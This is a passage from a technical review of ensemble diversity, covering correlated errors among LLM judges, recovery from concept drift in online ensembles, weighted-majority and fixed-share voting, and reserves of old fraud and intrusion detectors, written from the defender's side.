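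**Different training signals.** Models trained on different data or feedback also tend to share fewer errors. In *SynthAVE*, r averaged 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when one model had written all five. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model. Ron and colleagues also found little benefit from changing the language. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

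It may also matter when in training the differences arise. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues on reward models, which score another model's responses during its training. The study found that reward models make a better ensemble if they differ before their final training on human preferences than if they differ only in that last stage. Even then, all members still shared some failures.

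Lower correlation also does not always reduce joint failures. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models from five families and measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. With one way of reading the models' judgments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation (r) from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, r fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

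This can happen because of how r is defined. Two detectors with 10% error rates and r = 0.36 are both wrong on 4.2% of cases. If the operator replaces one with a less similar detector that has a 15% error rate, and r drops to 0.26, both are wrong on 4.3%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. Both kinds judged 5,003 items with human labels from seven benchmarks. When the first decision model made its most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated them, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the second, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Passing uncertain cases from a decision model to a language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the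 cut-offs chosen in hindsight. The second decision model was adapted from a language model, so the two kinds were less different than their outputs suggest.

Using models' internal activity instead of their written answers didn't make their errors less correlated either. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on that activity to recognise true claims. Two such classifiers wrongly accepted the same 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' written answers, but this was because each classifier was more accurate on its own. The correlation between their errors was 0.28, slightly higher than the 0.25 for the written answers.

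Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected ensemble members by how differently they write. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the responses in pairs. If two responses compress much better together than apart, they share patterns. They corrected the resulting score for length and character frequency, so it mainly reflects the order and structure of the text.

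Models that differed more on this score were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22). Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen to differ on the score gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones than groups of similar accuracy. Part of the drop in wrong answers came from questions left unanswered because no three models agreed. Five detectors choosing between "harmful" and "legitimate" always produce a majority, so a screening system might gain less.

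## Whether diversity speeds recovery or only softens the first fall

An ensemble can lose less accuracy than a single model when the data change and still take longer to regain what it lost. Suppose a single model and an ensemble both classify 95% of cases correctly before a change. The single model falls to 60% and then gains 3 percentage points per 100 cases. The ensemble falls only to 75% but gains 1 point per 100 cases, so the single model overtakes it after 750 cases. By the time both are back at 95%, the single model has made about 204 extra errors and the ensemble 200. If the data change again after only 500 cases, the single model has made about 138 extra errors by then and the ensemble about 88. A smaller initial drop therefore helps most when changes come in quick succession.

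### Varying diversity with one setting

Minku, White and Yao (2010), in *The Impact of Diversity on On-line Ensemble Learning*, tested which part of this curve diversity affects. They used online bagging, a form of bagging for data that arrive one case at a time. Each ensemble member trains on each labelled case K times, where K is drawn separately for each member and case from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Lowering λ increases diversity because members share fewer training cases. At the standard setting, λ = 1, a member skips about 37% of cases. At λ = 0.005, it trains on only about five in 1,000 cases, and two members hardly ever train on the same one.

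They measured diversity with the Q statistic, which compares two members' right and wrong answers. For example, suppose two members classify the same 100 cases:

| | Member B right | Member B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Member A right | 70 | 10 |
| Member A wrong | 10 | 10 |

Q multiplies the two counts where the members are both right or both wrong, multiplies the two counts where only one is right, and compares the products:

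Q = (70 × 10 − 10 × 10) / (70 × 10 + 10 × 10) = 600/800 = 0.75

Q lies between −1 and 1, and a high value means low diversity. For an ensemble, Q is the average over all pairs of members. Abassi (2019), in *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification*, notes that Q is 0 for independent members and that the error correlation r is never further from zero than Q. In this example r is 0.375, so a Q of 0.75 indicates less overlap than an r of 0.75 would.

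Minku and colleagues created six artificial two-class problems. In one, the class depends on whether a point lies inside a circle, and the drift enlarges the circle. Increasing the radius from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 changed the correct label for about 16%, 38% or 66% of possible inputs. The other problems used two sine curves, a line, a plane and a rule about the colour, shape and size of objects. Each problem had drifts of three severities and three speeds. The streams contained 1,000 or 2,000 cases, and the drift began halfway through. The ensembles had 25 decision trees, and λ ranged from 0.0005 to 1.

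Just before the drift, the best ensembles usually had a Q above 0.85. The best ensembles usually had a Q below 0.25 both a tenth of the way and halfway through the second half of the stream. By the end of the stream, ensembles with a Q above 0.95 were often among the best again. The plane and the object rule were the usual exceptions.

High diversity helped more when the drift was more severe, but the drift's speed made very little difference. The table gives the number of problems, out of six, on which the best setting below λ = 1 had a significantly different error from λ = 1. In these comparisons, the best lower setting was never clearly worse.

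| Time since the drift began, as a share of the second half | Mild drift | Medium drift | Severe drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| One half | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| All of it | 2 | 2 | 3 |

These counts are somewhat biased towards diversity, because they compare the best of seven lower settings of λ, chosen after the results were known, with a single standard one. An operator would have to choose λ before knowing what kind of drift was coming.

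Minku and colleagues plotted error over time for the most severe sudden drifts, comparing the setting that was best before the drift with the one that was best shortly after it. The more diverse ensemble had a lower error shortly after the drift on every problem except the object rule, where the two were similar. But the less diverse ensemble's error always fell faster, and by the end it was usually as low or lower. They concluded that diversity by itself reduces the first rise in error but does not speed up long-run recovery.

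The training rate explains the slow recovery. With λ = 0.005, the 1,000 cases after the drift give each tree only about five new training examples, roughly as many as it already has from the old concept, so the tree keeps making many of its old errors. Minku and colleagues found the same problem on real datasets in which they simulated drift by changing the labels. Ensembles with λ = 0.0005 never learned the new concept properly on data about cars and contraceptive choices.

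The softer fall may also be partly due to weak training. Lowering λ makes the members differ more, but it also gives them less training, and an ensemble that barely learned the old concept loses less accuracy when the concept changes. Suppose one ensemble is 95% accurate and another is 70% accurate, with errors spread evenly over the inputs. If a drift reverses the correct label for 80% of inputs, their accuracies become 23% and 38%, and the worse ensemble looks more robust. If the drift reverses only 16% of labels, the accuracies are 81% and 64%, and the better ensemble stays ahead. Weak training could thus account for some of the advantage under severe drift, even if disagreement between members contributed nothing. This explanation is less convincing for the mild drifts where diversity also helped.

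In *Diverse Instances-Weighting Ensemble based on Region Drift Disagreement for Concept Drift Adaptation*, Liu, Lu and Zhang (2020) say that experiments support the finding well but that no theory yet guarantees it more generally.

### Keeping a diverse ensemble in reserve

If low diversity is better in stable periods and high diversity is better just after a change, an operator could run both kinds of ensemble. Minku and Yao (2012), in *DDD*, built a method on this idea, Diversity for Dealing with Drifts. An alarm monitors the number of cases between one error and the next, and goes off when the gaps become much shorter. Each ensemble's role depends on whether the alarm has gone off:

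| Ensemble | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Old, low diversity | Learns and makes every decision | Keeps learning and votes |
| Old, high diversity | Learns but does not vote | Switches to low-diversity learning and votes |
| New, low diversity | Does not exist yet | Learns from scratch and votes |
| New, high diversity | Does not exist yet | Learns from scratch but does not vote |

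The switch in the second row deals with the slow recovery. The old high-diversity ensemble has learned the old concept only partly, so raising its λ to 1 lets it learn the new concept at the normal rate while using whatever carries over from the old concept.

After an alarm, each voting ensemble's weight depends on its accuracy since the alarm. An extra factor W multiplies the weight of the old low-diversity ensemble, and the weights then add up to 1. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies of the new low-diversity, old low-diversity and old high-diversity ensembles, the weights are

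A₁/S, W·A₂/S and A₃/S, where S = A₁ + W·A₂ + A₃

For example, with accuracies of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 and W = 1, the weights are 0.33, 0.28 and 0.39. With W = 3, the old low-diversity ensemble has a weight of 0.54 and decides every case alone. A large W therefore protects the system if the alarm was false, but makes it slower to adapt if the alarm was real.

The system returns to normal when the new low-diversity ensemble becomes the most accurate of the three, or when the old high-diversity ensemble is more accurate than both others by a clear margin. In the second case, the old high-diversity ensemble takes over the decisions. If another alarm comes before the system returns to normal, the system compares the new low-diversity ensemble with the old high-diversity one and keeps the more accurate as its old low-diversity ensemble.

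Before testing the complete method, Minku and Yao compared the ensembles' accuracy assuming perfectly timed drift detection. The old high-diversity ensemble was usually the most accurate after mild, sudden drifts. The new low-diversity ensemble was usually best after severe, sudden drifts, although the old high-diversity ensemble matched it on half the problems. During slow drifts, the old low-diversity ensemble did well at first because many cases still followed the old concept, and the old high-diversity ensemble did well later.

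### DDD against its rivals

Minku and Yao compared DDD with two other methods. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) uses the same kind of alarm but discards the old ensemble and trains a new one. Dynamic Weighted Majority (DWM) has no alarm, and instead reduces the weight of members that make errors and adds new members over time. The table shows how often DDD was more accurate, about equally accurate or less accurate on the artificial streams after the drift:

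| Comparison | Better | Similar | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| With EDDM, all drifts | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| With EDDM, mild drifts | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| With EDDM, medium drifts | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| With EDDM, severe drifts | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| With DWM, all drifts | 59% | 25% | 15% |

DDD's advantage over EDDM was largest for mild drifts, whereas in the earlier experiment diversity mattered most for severe ones. This is probably because the baselines differed. The earlier baseline was a well-trained old ensemble that had to unlearn a great deal after a severe drift, while EDDM starts again from scratch and has nothing to unlearn. An operator who can detect a severe change promptly and retrain from scratch needs a diverse ensemble much less.

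These results also don't isolate the effect of diversity. DDD keeps both low- and high-diversity old ensembles, and the comparisons did not include a version that kept only the low-diversity one. In some cases DDD beat EDDM because EDDM had to relearn a concept after a false alarm.

Minku and Yao deliberately triggered false alarms on streams that had not yet changed. With W = 3, DDD was almost as accurate as an ensemble that ignored alarms, which is the ideal response to a false one. With W = 1, it lost somewhat more accuracy, but still less than EDDM. This could be useful against an attacker who sets off alarms on purpose, since a false alarm doesn't immediately destroy what the system has learned. The extra ensembles add little overhead, with DDD likely to use about 1.22 times as much time and memory as EDDM.

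DDD's results on real data were mixed. On 45,312 records of electricity prices, it was more accurate than both rivals. But the alarm went off too rarely, so Minku and Yao made DDD act as if it had gone off every 5 or 45 cases, depending on the type of model. The higher accuracy therefore supports keeping several ensembles more than it supports the alarm.

The credit card data covered 50,000 clients of a Brazilian retail chain, about a fifth of them classed as bad. All three methods had similar accuracy, and the alarm almost never went off, probably because the data contained no drift. Despite their high accuracy, all three missed a large share of the bad clients. When Minku and Yao changed the training rates to give bad clients more weight, DDD missed the smallest share. This result shows that training rates can help with rare cases, but it provides little evidence about recovery.

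The intrusion data contained 494,020 network connections and switched abruptly and repeatedly between attacks and normal traffic. With neural networks as members, DDD was less accurate than DWM in the first and last thirds of the stream. With naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, it was about as accurate or slightly better. The neural networks triggered more than twice as many alarms as naive Bayes, many of them probably false, and repeated alarms caused DDD to replace old ensembles that would have been useful when the earlier traffic returned. DDD can therefore tolerate an isolated false alarm better than a series of them.

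### Later tests of the claim

Some later methods raise diversity when accuracy falls. Abadifard, Gheibuni and colleagues (2023), in *DynED*, keep a pool of up to 500 classifiers, of which ten vote at any time. The method selects them one by one, choosing the classifier with the highest value of

λ × accuracy − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to any classifier already chosen

Here λ is the importance of accuracy relative to diversity, not a training rate. If the ensemble's accuracy has fallen since the last check, the method lowers λ by 0.1, so diversity counts for more in the next selection. Otherwise, it raises λ by 0.1.

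On fifteen datasets, DynED averaged 89.57% accuracy, compared with 88.78% for the strongest rival, Streaming Random Patches (SRP), which trains each member on random selections of features and examples. DynED was significantly better than only one of its five rivals, and without two of the datasets, SRP would have been very slightly ahead on average. DynED also had trouble with continuous drift. On one stream with this kind of drift, it reached 85.02%, while a method that compares new cases with stored examples reached 97.34%.

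Even a clear win would not have settled whether diversity speeds recovery, because Abadifard and colleagues report accuracy over the whole stream and did not measure the first fall or the recovery time separately. DynED also has a much larger reserve of classifiers than an ordinary ensemble, so its results combine the effects of diversity and of having more models to choose from. The choice of diversity measure mattered little, with three of the four measures tested giving averages between 89.38% and 89.57%.

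Larger ensembles don't easily solve the problem. In *Ensemble Performance Through the Lens of Linear Independence of Classifier Votes*, Bektas and Can (2025) found that online bagging stops improving beyond a certain ensemble size, and that a more complex method that recalculates the members' weights could become unstable at high diversity.

The most direct evidence on the source of recovery comes from *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026). They studied the Adaptive Random Forest, a widely used ensemble that gives each tree its own drift alarm and replaces the tree when the alarm goes off. They replayed artificial streams from the moment of a sudden drift, switching off different parts of how the forest adapts. Continued learning in the existing trees removed 98.6% of the extra error. The first replacement removed 0.71%, and later replacements another 0.56%.

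Having several trees did make the forest react sooner than a single adaptive tree, because only one of its ten alarms had to go off. The forest made its first replacement at least four times sooner on average when the drift raised the error rate by 14 percentage points, and about eight times sooner when the rise was 33 points. Ten identical trees would have had no such advantage, so differences between members sped up this part of the response. But for medium-sized drifts, the time of the first replacement was almost unrelated to the time of full recovery (a rank correlation of 0.13).

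Fast learning can also hide a change from the operator. Minato and colleagues used an alarm that went off when the forest's accumulated errors passed a high threshold. It detected none of 100 drifts that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, because the forest recovered before the total got that high. When the forest could not replace trees, the alarm detected 49. An alarm that compared error rates in different time windows largely avoided the problem. *Ensemble Diversity in Evolving Data Streams* (Brzezinski and Stefanowski, 2016) found that alarms based on three diversity measures detected changes about as well as one based on accuracy.

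Other recent work also suggests that recovery comes mainly from learning. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026) compared several ensembles on artificial streams and found that most recovered to similar levels soon after each drift. The ensembles differed mainly because of how they reacted to drift, and the type of tree mattered little. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026) uses online bagging in a drift detector and raises the training rate when the error is high, so that members learn faster. DDD makes the same kind of switch after an alarm, whereas DynED responds to falling accuracy by favouring diversity.

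A model can recover quickly even without members that specialise in different things. In *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) tested large pretrained models that classify each new case by reading a stored set of recent labelled examples. These models adapt without retraining as new examples replace old ones. On an artificial stream of loan applications, they recovered quickly after the first sudden drift. SRP recovered late, and the Adaptive Random Forest had not regained even the lowest accuracy level that Verma and colleagues tracked by the time the next drift came, 7,500 cases later. The Adaptive Random Forest recovered fast in the other study, which suggests that an ensemble's recovery speed depends heavily on what has changed.

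The pretrained models needed a lot of computation. The most accurate took 167 milliseconds per case on average, compared with about 8 for SRP, even though it ran on more powerful hardware. They also needed fresh labels. When one updated its stored examples only once every 1,000 cases, its accuracy on data from electricity meters fell from 90.6% to 71.0%.

Together, the later studies suggest that recovery comes mostly from learning on new cases. They offer much less evidence on whether diversity softens the first fall, because none of them varied diversity alone and measured that fall.

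### Streams without an opponent

None of these streams contains an attacker who reacts to the retrained model. The researchers fixed the new concept in the artificial streams in advance, so every ensemble faced the same change whatever it had learned. The attacks in the intrusion data are recordings, so they could not respond to DDD or the other methods. A diverse ensemble that copes well with an arbitrary change might do no better than a less diverse one against a change that an attacker designed after probing the model.

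DDD's high-diversity ensemble could help here. It doesn't vote before an alarm, so an attacker can't probe it, much like the hidden detector described earlier. But it uses the same features as the ensemble that does vote, so an attack may fool both. Minku and Yao did not test this. After the alarm, the high-diversity ensemble begins to vote, and the attacker can start probing it.

An attacker can also choose when to change tactics. In the artificial streams, the ensembles usually had 500 or 1,000 labelled cases to learn a new, unchanging concept, and the less diverse ones had usually caught up by the end. An attacker who changes tactics sooner could keep the system in the early period, where high diversity did best. But all these experiments except Verma and colleagues' tests of delayed labels supplied the correct label straight after each prediction. When labels arrive late, an attacker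 may change tactics before the defender has any new labelled cases to learn from.

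## Whether a reserve of old detectors helps when tactics change again

An attacker who keeps changing tactics may return to one that the defender has already learned to catch. A detector trained on that tactic could be useful immediately, while a new detector would have to wait for labelled examples. But by then the old detector may have caught nothing for months, and many methods designed for data that changes over time would have deleted it, retrained it or reduced its vote to almost nothing.

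Old tactics do come back, at least in online retail. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Booking.com, reports that fraudsters "occasionally retry old attempts" to check whether the system still catches them. It gives no figure for how often this happens. It also describes how investigators write rules against a new attack and later retire them, which could help such retries succeed. A model retrained only on recent cases could have the same weakness, because fraudsters mostly stop using a blocked tactic, so recent data contain few examples of it.

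The simplest reserve keeps every old detector running under the any-alarm rule. It would catch a returning tactic immediately, but the false alarms of all the old detectors would add up. Weighted voting is meant to avoid this by weighting each detector's vote according to its recent record.

### How a weighted vote forgets

Littlestone and Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* considers a pool of predictors in which one will probably do well, but nobody knows which. All predictors start with the same weight, and the system chooses the prediction with the most total weight behind it. When the correct label arrives, the system multiplies the weight of every predictor that was wrong by a fixed factor, here ½.

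A short calculation limits the number of errors. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side and is now halved, so the total falls to at most ¾ of what it was. If there are n members with starting weight 1 and the vote has made M errors, the total is at most n(¾)ᴹ. A member with m errors still has weight (½)ᵐ, which cannot exceed the total. Therefore

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

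If the best of three members makes 10 errors, the vote makes at most 27. The bound's weakness is that it compares the vote with the best single member over the whole period, and every member may do badly in some part of that period if tactics change.

Suppose three detectors vote with equal starting weights, and a detector's weight halves each time it misses an attack. Detector A catches the current tactic, while B and C miss it 20 times, leaving each with less than a millionth of A's weight. The attacker then returns to a tactic that only B catches. A's weight falls to B's after 20 misses, but C also votes with A, so the system misses 21 attacks before B can outvote them both. If B had made 200 errors earlier, the system would miss 201.

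An attacker might exploit this forgetting by placing genuine orders that look like an old fraud, so that the old detector raises false alarms and loses its weight before the real attack.

### Returning a share of the weight

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, changed the method so that no member's weight can shrink indefinitely relative to the others. After each case, the system first applies the penalty for errors:

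vᵢ = wᵢ × ½ if member i was wrong, and vᵢ = wᵢ if it was right

Each member then gives a fraction α of its weight to the others in equal parts. The new weight of member i is

(1 − α)vᵢ + α/(n − 1) × (the sum of vⱼ over all other members)

This rule is called fixed share. The second step redistributes weight among the members without changing the total, so a member with little weight always receives some from the member with the most.

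With α = 1%, the example turns out very differently:

| | No sharing | 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| B's weight relative to A's after 20 errors by B | 1/1,048,576 | about 1/99 |
| Attacks missed before B outvotes A and C | 21 | 7 |
| Attacks missed if B had first made 200 errors | 201 | 7 |

B's weight stops falling at about a hundredth of A's, and seven halvings are enough to close that gap, so it no longer matters how long B failed earlier. This floor also limits what an attacker can gain by discrediting a detector in advance. While A remains the best, B and C together hold only about 2% of the weight, so they cannot outvote it.

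The seven errors count only once they are labelled, however, and fraud labels often arrive late. If a fraudster makes 20 attempts a day and the labels arrive ten days late, 200 attempts will get through before the weights begin to change.

### What the guarantee covers

Fixed share allows a comparison with the best sequence of members, such as A for the first 300 cases, B for the next 500 and A again for the rest. Let T be the number of cases, k the number of times the sequence switches, and m the errors it makes. The argument used for the plain vote then gives

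M ≤ 2.41 × [m + log₂ n + k log₂((n − 1)/α) + (T − k − 1) log₂(1/(1 − α))]

The k term is the penalty for each switch, and the last term is the penalty for sharing weight when no switch is needed. For three detectors, 1,000 cases, two switches and a 1% share, the terms after m add up to about 31. If the best sequence makes 20 errors, the vote makes at most 123.

That limit is loose, partly because a yes-or-no vote that is narrowly wrong counts as a full error. Herbster and Warmuth obtained a better result by measuring loss on graded predictions. The extra loss over the best sequence grows only in proportion to k log n + k log(T/k), with no multiplier on the loss of the sequence itself. When the loss on each case is at most one, they could also replace T with the loss of the best sequence, so the extra loss no longer depends on how long the system has been running.

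Choosing α well requires a guess at how often the best member will change. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* showed how to tune α automatically. The extra loss is the same as for estimating a coin's bias from its tosses, but the memory needed grows with the number of members times the number of cases.

None of these results helps if no member catches the new tactic. Suppose all three detectors miss the same 500 attacks among 1,000 cases. Every sequence of members then makes at least 500 errors, and the formula's upper limit on the vote's errors is above 1,200, more than the number of cases. The vote will miss all 500 attacks whatever the weights are, so the operator needs some other way to get them labelled.

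The guarantee also weakens as the attacker switches more often, since each switch adds to the permitted loss. An attacker with two old tactics could alternate between them, getting a few attacks through each time before the weights adjust. The any-alarm rule may be a better choice against that attacker, despite its false alarms.

### Choosing which old models to keep

An operator cannot store every past model indefinitely, and using them all can reduce accuracy. McKay, Griffiths and Taylor (2021), in *Conceptually Diverse Base Model Selection for Meta-Learners in Concept Drifting Data Streams*, point out that a system that uses a small window of recent data to learn how to combine many old models can overfit to chance patterns in that window. Keeping only the newest models avoids this but may discard a model that would be useful if an old concept returns. They selected models that were relevant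 to current data but had learned from different kinds of data. This method was about as accurate as selecting by recent performance or by overlap in predictions, and its main advantage was shorter computing time.

Chiu and Minku (2020), in *A Diversity Framework for Dealing with Multiple Types of Concept Drift*, made diversity the rule for what to remember. When the memory is full, their method compares an incoming model with the most similar stored one, using the Q statistic, and keeps only one of the two. After a drift alarm it works as follows:

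1. It groups the stored models by which recent cases they classify correctly. Models that make the same mistakes have probably learned the same concept.
2. It takes the most thoroughly trained model from each group to form a diverse ensemble, whose members have equal votes.
3. As in DDD, this ensemble votes alongside the old ensemble and a new one, with weights based on accuracy since the alarm.
4. After a further batch of labelled cases, it groups the models again. If the newly trained model falls into a group with old ones, the method treats the concept as a returning one and brings those old models back.

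This extends DDD, whose reserve ensemble learns only from the period just before the alarm and so has no record of older concepts.

Chiu and Minku compared their method with six others on 20 artificial and three real streams, running each 30 times. They used the same kind of decision tree in every method and tuned each method's settings. The table shows some of the results. RCD stores old models with samples of their data and recalls a model when new data resemble its sample. OAUE has no drift alarm and continually replaces its weakest members.

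| Stream | Does an old concept return? | Chiu and Minku's method | DDD | RCD | OAUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curves, four sudden changes | Yes | 95.9% | 93.8% | 94.1% | 91.6% |
| Loan approvals, four sudden changes | Yes | 83.9% | 79.8% | 78.0% | 84.5% |
| Loan approvals, five sudden changes | Almost (6% of labels differ) | 79.5% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 81.8% |
| Sine curves, two gradual changes | Yes | 87.7% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 85.9% |
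| Sensor readings (real) | Unknown | 89.4% | 85.8% | 53.4% | 92.3% |

The method did best when a concept returned or resembled an earlier one. On the first stream, it wrongly matched a new concept to an old one that labelled 27% of inputs differently, but recalling the old models still sped up its recovery. Its lead over DDD on this stream was not statistically significant.

OAUE did about as well as Chiu and Minku's method on the loan and sensor streams without a store of old models. On the stream with two gradual changes, Chiu and Minku's method did slightly but significantly worse than DDD and their own earlier memory method, which reached 88.3%. The newer method had stored models trained during the first transition, when cases from both concepts were mixed, and recalled these instead of models trained only on the returning concept. An attacker who phases in a new tactic slowly could cause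 the same problem.

These comparisons don't show how much diversity itself contributed, because none of the rival methods had the same memory with a different rule for discarding models. The method could hold between 35 and 260 models, depending on its settings, and larger memories generally gave slightly higher accuracy.

### Recalling an old concept or relearning it

*Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one pretrained model throughout to separate the value of memory from most other differences. Like the models that Verma and colleagues tested, this model adapts by changing its stored examples, so storing an old detector means storing the examples that produced it. The paper compared recalling old examples with a reset, which discards all stored examples at a drift alarm and starts collecting again.

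Recall can only help while relearning is incomplete. Suppose data arrive in batches of B cases, each concept lasts for J batches, and labels come one batch late. If the recalled examples give accuracy a₀ and relearning from n new cases gives a(n), the average gain from recall is

(1/J) × the sum of max(0, a₀ − a(jB)) for j = 1 to J − 1

apart from a small term for the first batch, when the system has no labels from the current period. The formula assumes that each stored set contains a single concept and that the system can clearly tell which set is best.

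For example, recalled examples might give 90% accuracy, while relearning reaches 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90% after one, two, three, four and five batches, then stays at 90%. If the concept lasts five batches, the average gain from recall is (30 + 20 + 10 + 5 + 0)/5, or 13 percentage points. If it lasts twenty, the average gain is only 3.25 points. If one batch of new labels is enough to reach 90%, the old examples add nothing.

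The experiments followed this pattern. On artificial concepts that took more than 1,000 cases to learn, recall beat a reset by up to 8.5 points. On six standard stream generators, whose concepts took about 200 cases to learn, the gain was 0.1 points. Most of the artificial streams in the earlier studies come from generators of this kind, so those studies may understate how much a reserve could help against a tactic that is hard to learn.

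Storing examples in the wrong groups was worse than storing none. When Wu and colleagues cut eight streams into fixed blocks that matched the changes, recall scored 3.1 points higher than a reset. When they moved the changes 200 cases into the blocks, so that many blocks mixed two concepts, recall scored 3.7 points lower than a reset. Cutting the stream at detected changes mostly solved this problem, and recall then did better than a reset on 70 of 72 new artificial streams.

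On 29 real streams, removing the stored examples lowered accuracy on 28, but only by 0.35 points on average. A simpler system that kept the latest 3,000 cases was more accurate on 21 of the 29 and needed about 2.5 times less computation. The system with stored examples was still slightly more accurate on average because it did much better on a few streams with sharp changes, including one with a daily cycle. On nine further segments of ransomware payments and network attacks, the data closest to fraud and intrusion detection, it averaged 98.59% accuracy, against 98.57% for a system that kept the latest 1,000 cases.

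Those real streams may contain few returning tactics, and the recorded attackers were not reacting to this system. An attacker who knew that the defender had a short memory would have more reason to reuse an old tactic.

### Reweighting detectors at Amazon

Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in use at Amazon that continually adjusts how much several fraud detectors count. It adds up the detectors' scores, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the total into a probability of fraud, y. When the true label z arrives (1 for fraud, 0 for honest), it changes the weights by

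new weights = old weights + a × K × (z − y)

K depends on the detectors' scores for that order and on how uncertain the system is about the weights. Increasing a gives new cases more influence, and a value above 2 also increases the uncertainty, which makes the system forget old cases faster. Because the formula adds to the weights rather than multiplying them, a detector with almost no weight can regain influence without a long series of halvings.

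The system also learns more from orders near the threshold for investigation. Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters who probe the system to settle on orders that narrowly pass, so orders near the threshold are the most likely to reveal a current tactic.

Their main evidence is a chart of losses from missed fraud, with and without the reweighting, in the part of Amazon's system where they introduced it. Losses were visibly lower with reweighting, but they give no figure for the reduction. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of keeping a neglected detector from the benefit of adjusting the weights of detectors that were already useful.

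An artificial test addresses the question more directly. It combined two detectors, one nearly perfect and the other nearly random, which swapped roles partway through. With fixed weights, the loss stayed high after the swap. The versions with adaptive weights recovered, and the one that discounted older results faster recovered sooner. But the test always included one good detector, and a new tactic may leave none.

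### Weights that lag behind a change

An ensemble can lose the benefit of having the right member if its vote weights change too slowly. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* reports a possible case on streams where the label depends on whether the sum of two features passes a threshold. Two ensembles, Streaming Random Patches and Leveraging Bagging, had the lowest F1 right after each drift. The paper attributes this to trees built on features that no longer mattered keeping the large vote weights they had earned under the old concept.

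That explanation is doubtful for these streams. According to the paper, each drift moves only the threshold, and the same two features matter throughout. The experiment also compared whole ensembles and did not include versions with equal votes. On the loan streams, weighting by accuracy seemed to help Streaming Random Patches because trees with the features relevant to the current concept dominated the vote.

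The three-detector example is better evidence that old weights can delay recovery, because the delay there follows directly from the arithmetic. Several of the methods above include a remedy. Chiu and Minku reset the weights after an alarm and give the recalled models equal votes. Wu and colleagues weight stored examples only by their performance on the latest labelled batch. This weighting reacts quickly but can follow chance fluctuations, and on one real stream it left the system 2.3 points below a simple window of recent cases. They then mixed the system's predictions with those of the window, using weights based on about the last ten batches, which cut the largest shortfall to 0.25 points.

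### When adaptation hides the change

DDD and Chiu and Minku's method bring in their reserves only after an alarm, so they depend on the alarm noticing the change. But as Minato and colleagues found, an adaptive ensemble can recover before an alarm based on accumulated errors goes off. If eₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, p₀ is the usual error rate and δ is a small allowance, the total after case t is

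Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − p₀ − δ)

and the alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 25, the error rate rises by 33 percentage points and δ is 0.01. The total grows by about 0.32 per case, so the alarm needs about 78 cases. If the ensemble recovers after 50, the total reaches only about 16 and then declines.

Larger changes can be harder to detect for this reason. With a threshold of 25, the alarm detected none of the drifts that raised the error rate by less than 11 points, 92% of those that raised it by about 33 points, and 4% of those that raised it by 50, because the largest changes made the forest adapt fastest. On 1,080 simulated financial series, an accumulating alarm detected no changes when it monitored an adaptive forest, compared with 932 when it monitored a single tree that did not replace itself.

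If the ensemble has already recovered, a missed alarm may reduce accuracy only slightly at first. But the operator doesn't learn that an attack took place, and a memory that uses the alarm to separate concepts will store the old and new cases together. Wu and colleagues' experiment with misplaced boundaries shows how damaging that can be when a concept returns.

Minato and colleagues found no remedy without drawbacks. When the forest could not replace its trees, the alarm detected 913 of the 1,080 changes, but in a separate test that forest's accuracy after the most severe change was about 24 points lower than the adaptive forest's. A windowed alarm detected 1,063 of the changes with the adaptive forest, but windowed alarms did poorly on noisier data about flying insects. On the same insect data, an accumulating alarm went off 86 times for a single real change, compared with 7 times when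 it monitored the single tree. New, barely trained trees probably caused bursts of errors that looked like drift.

Fixed share avoids this problem because it adjusts the weights after every labelled case and needs no alarm. An operator could also let the adaptive ensemble make decisions while an alarm monitors a frozen detector from the reserve. The frozen detector's errors would persist after a change, giving the alarm time to trigger. Minato and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would work only if the frozen detector was still accurate on ordinary traffic before the attack.

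## Whether varied exploration finds the new tactic

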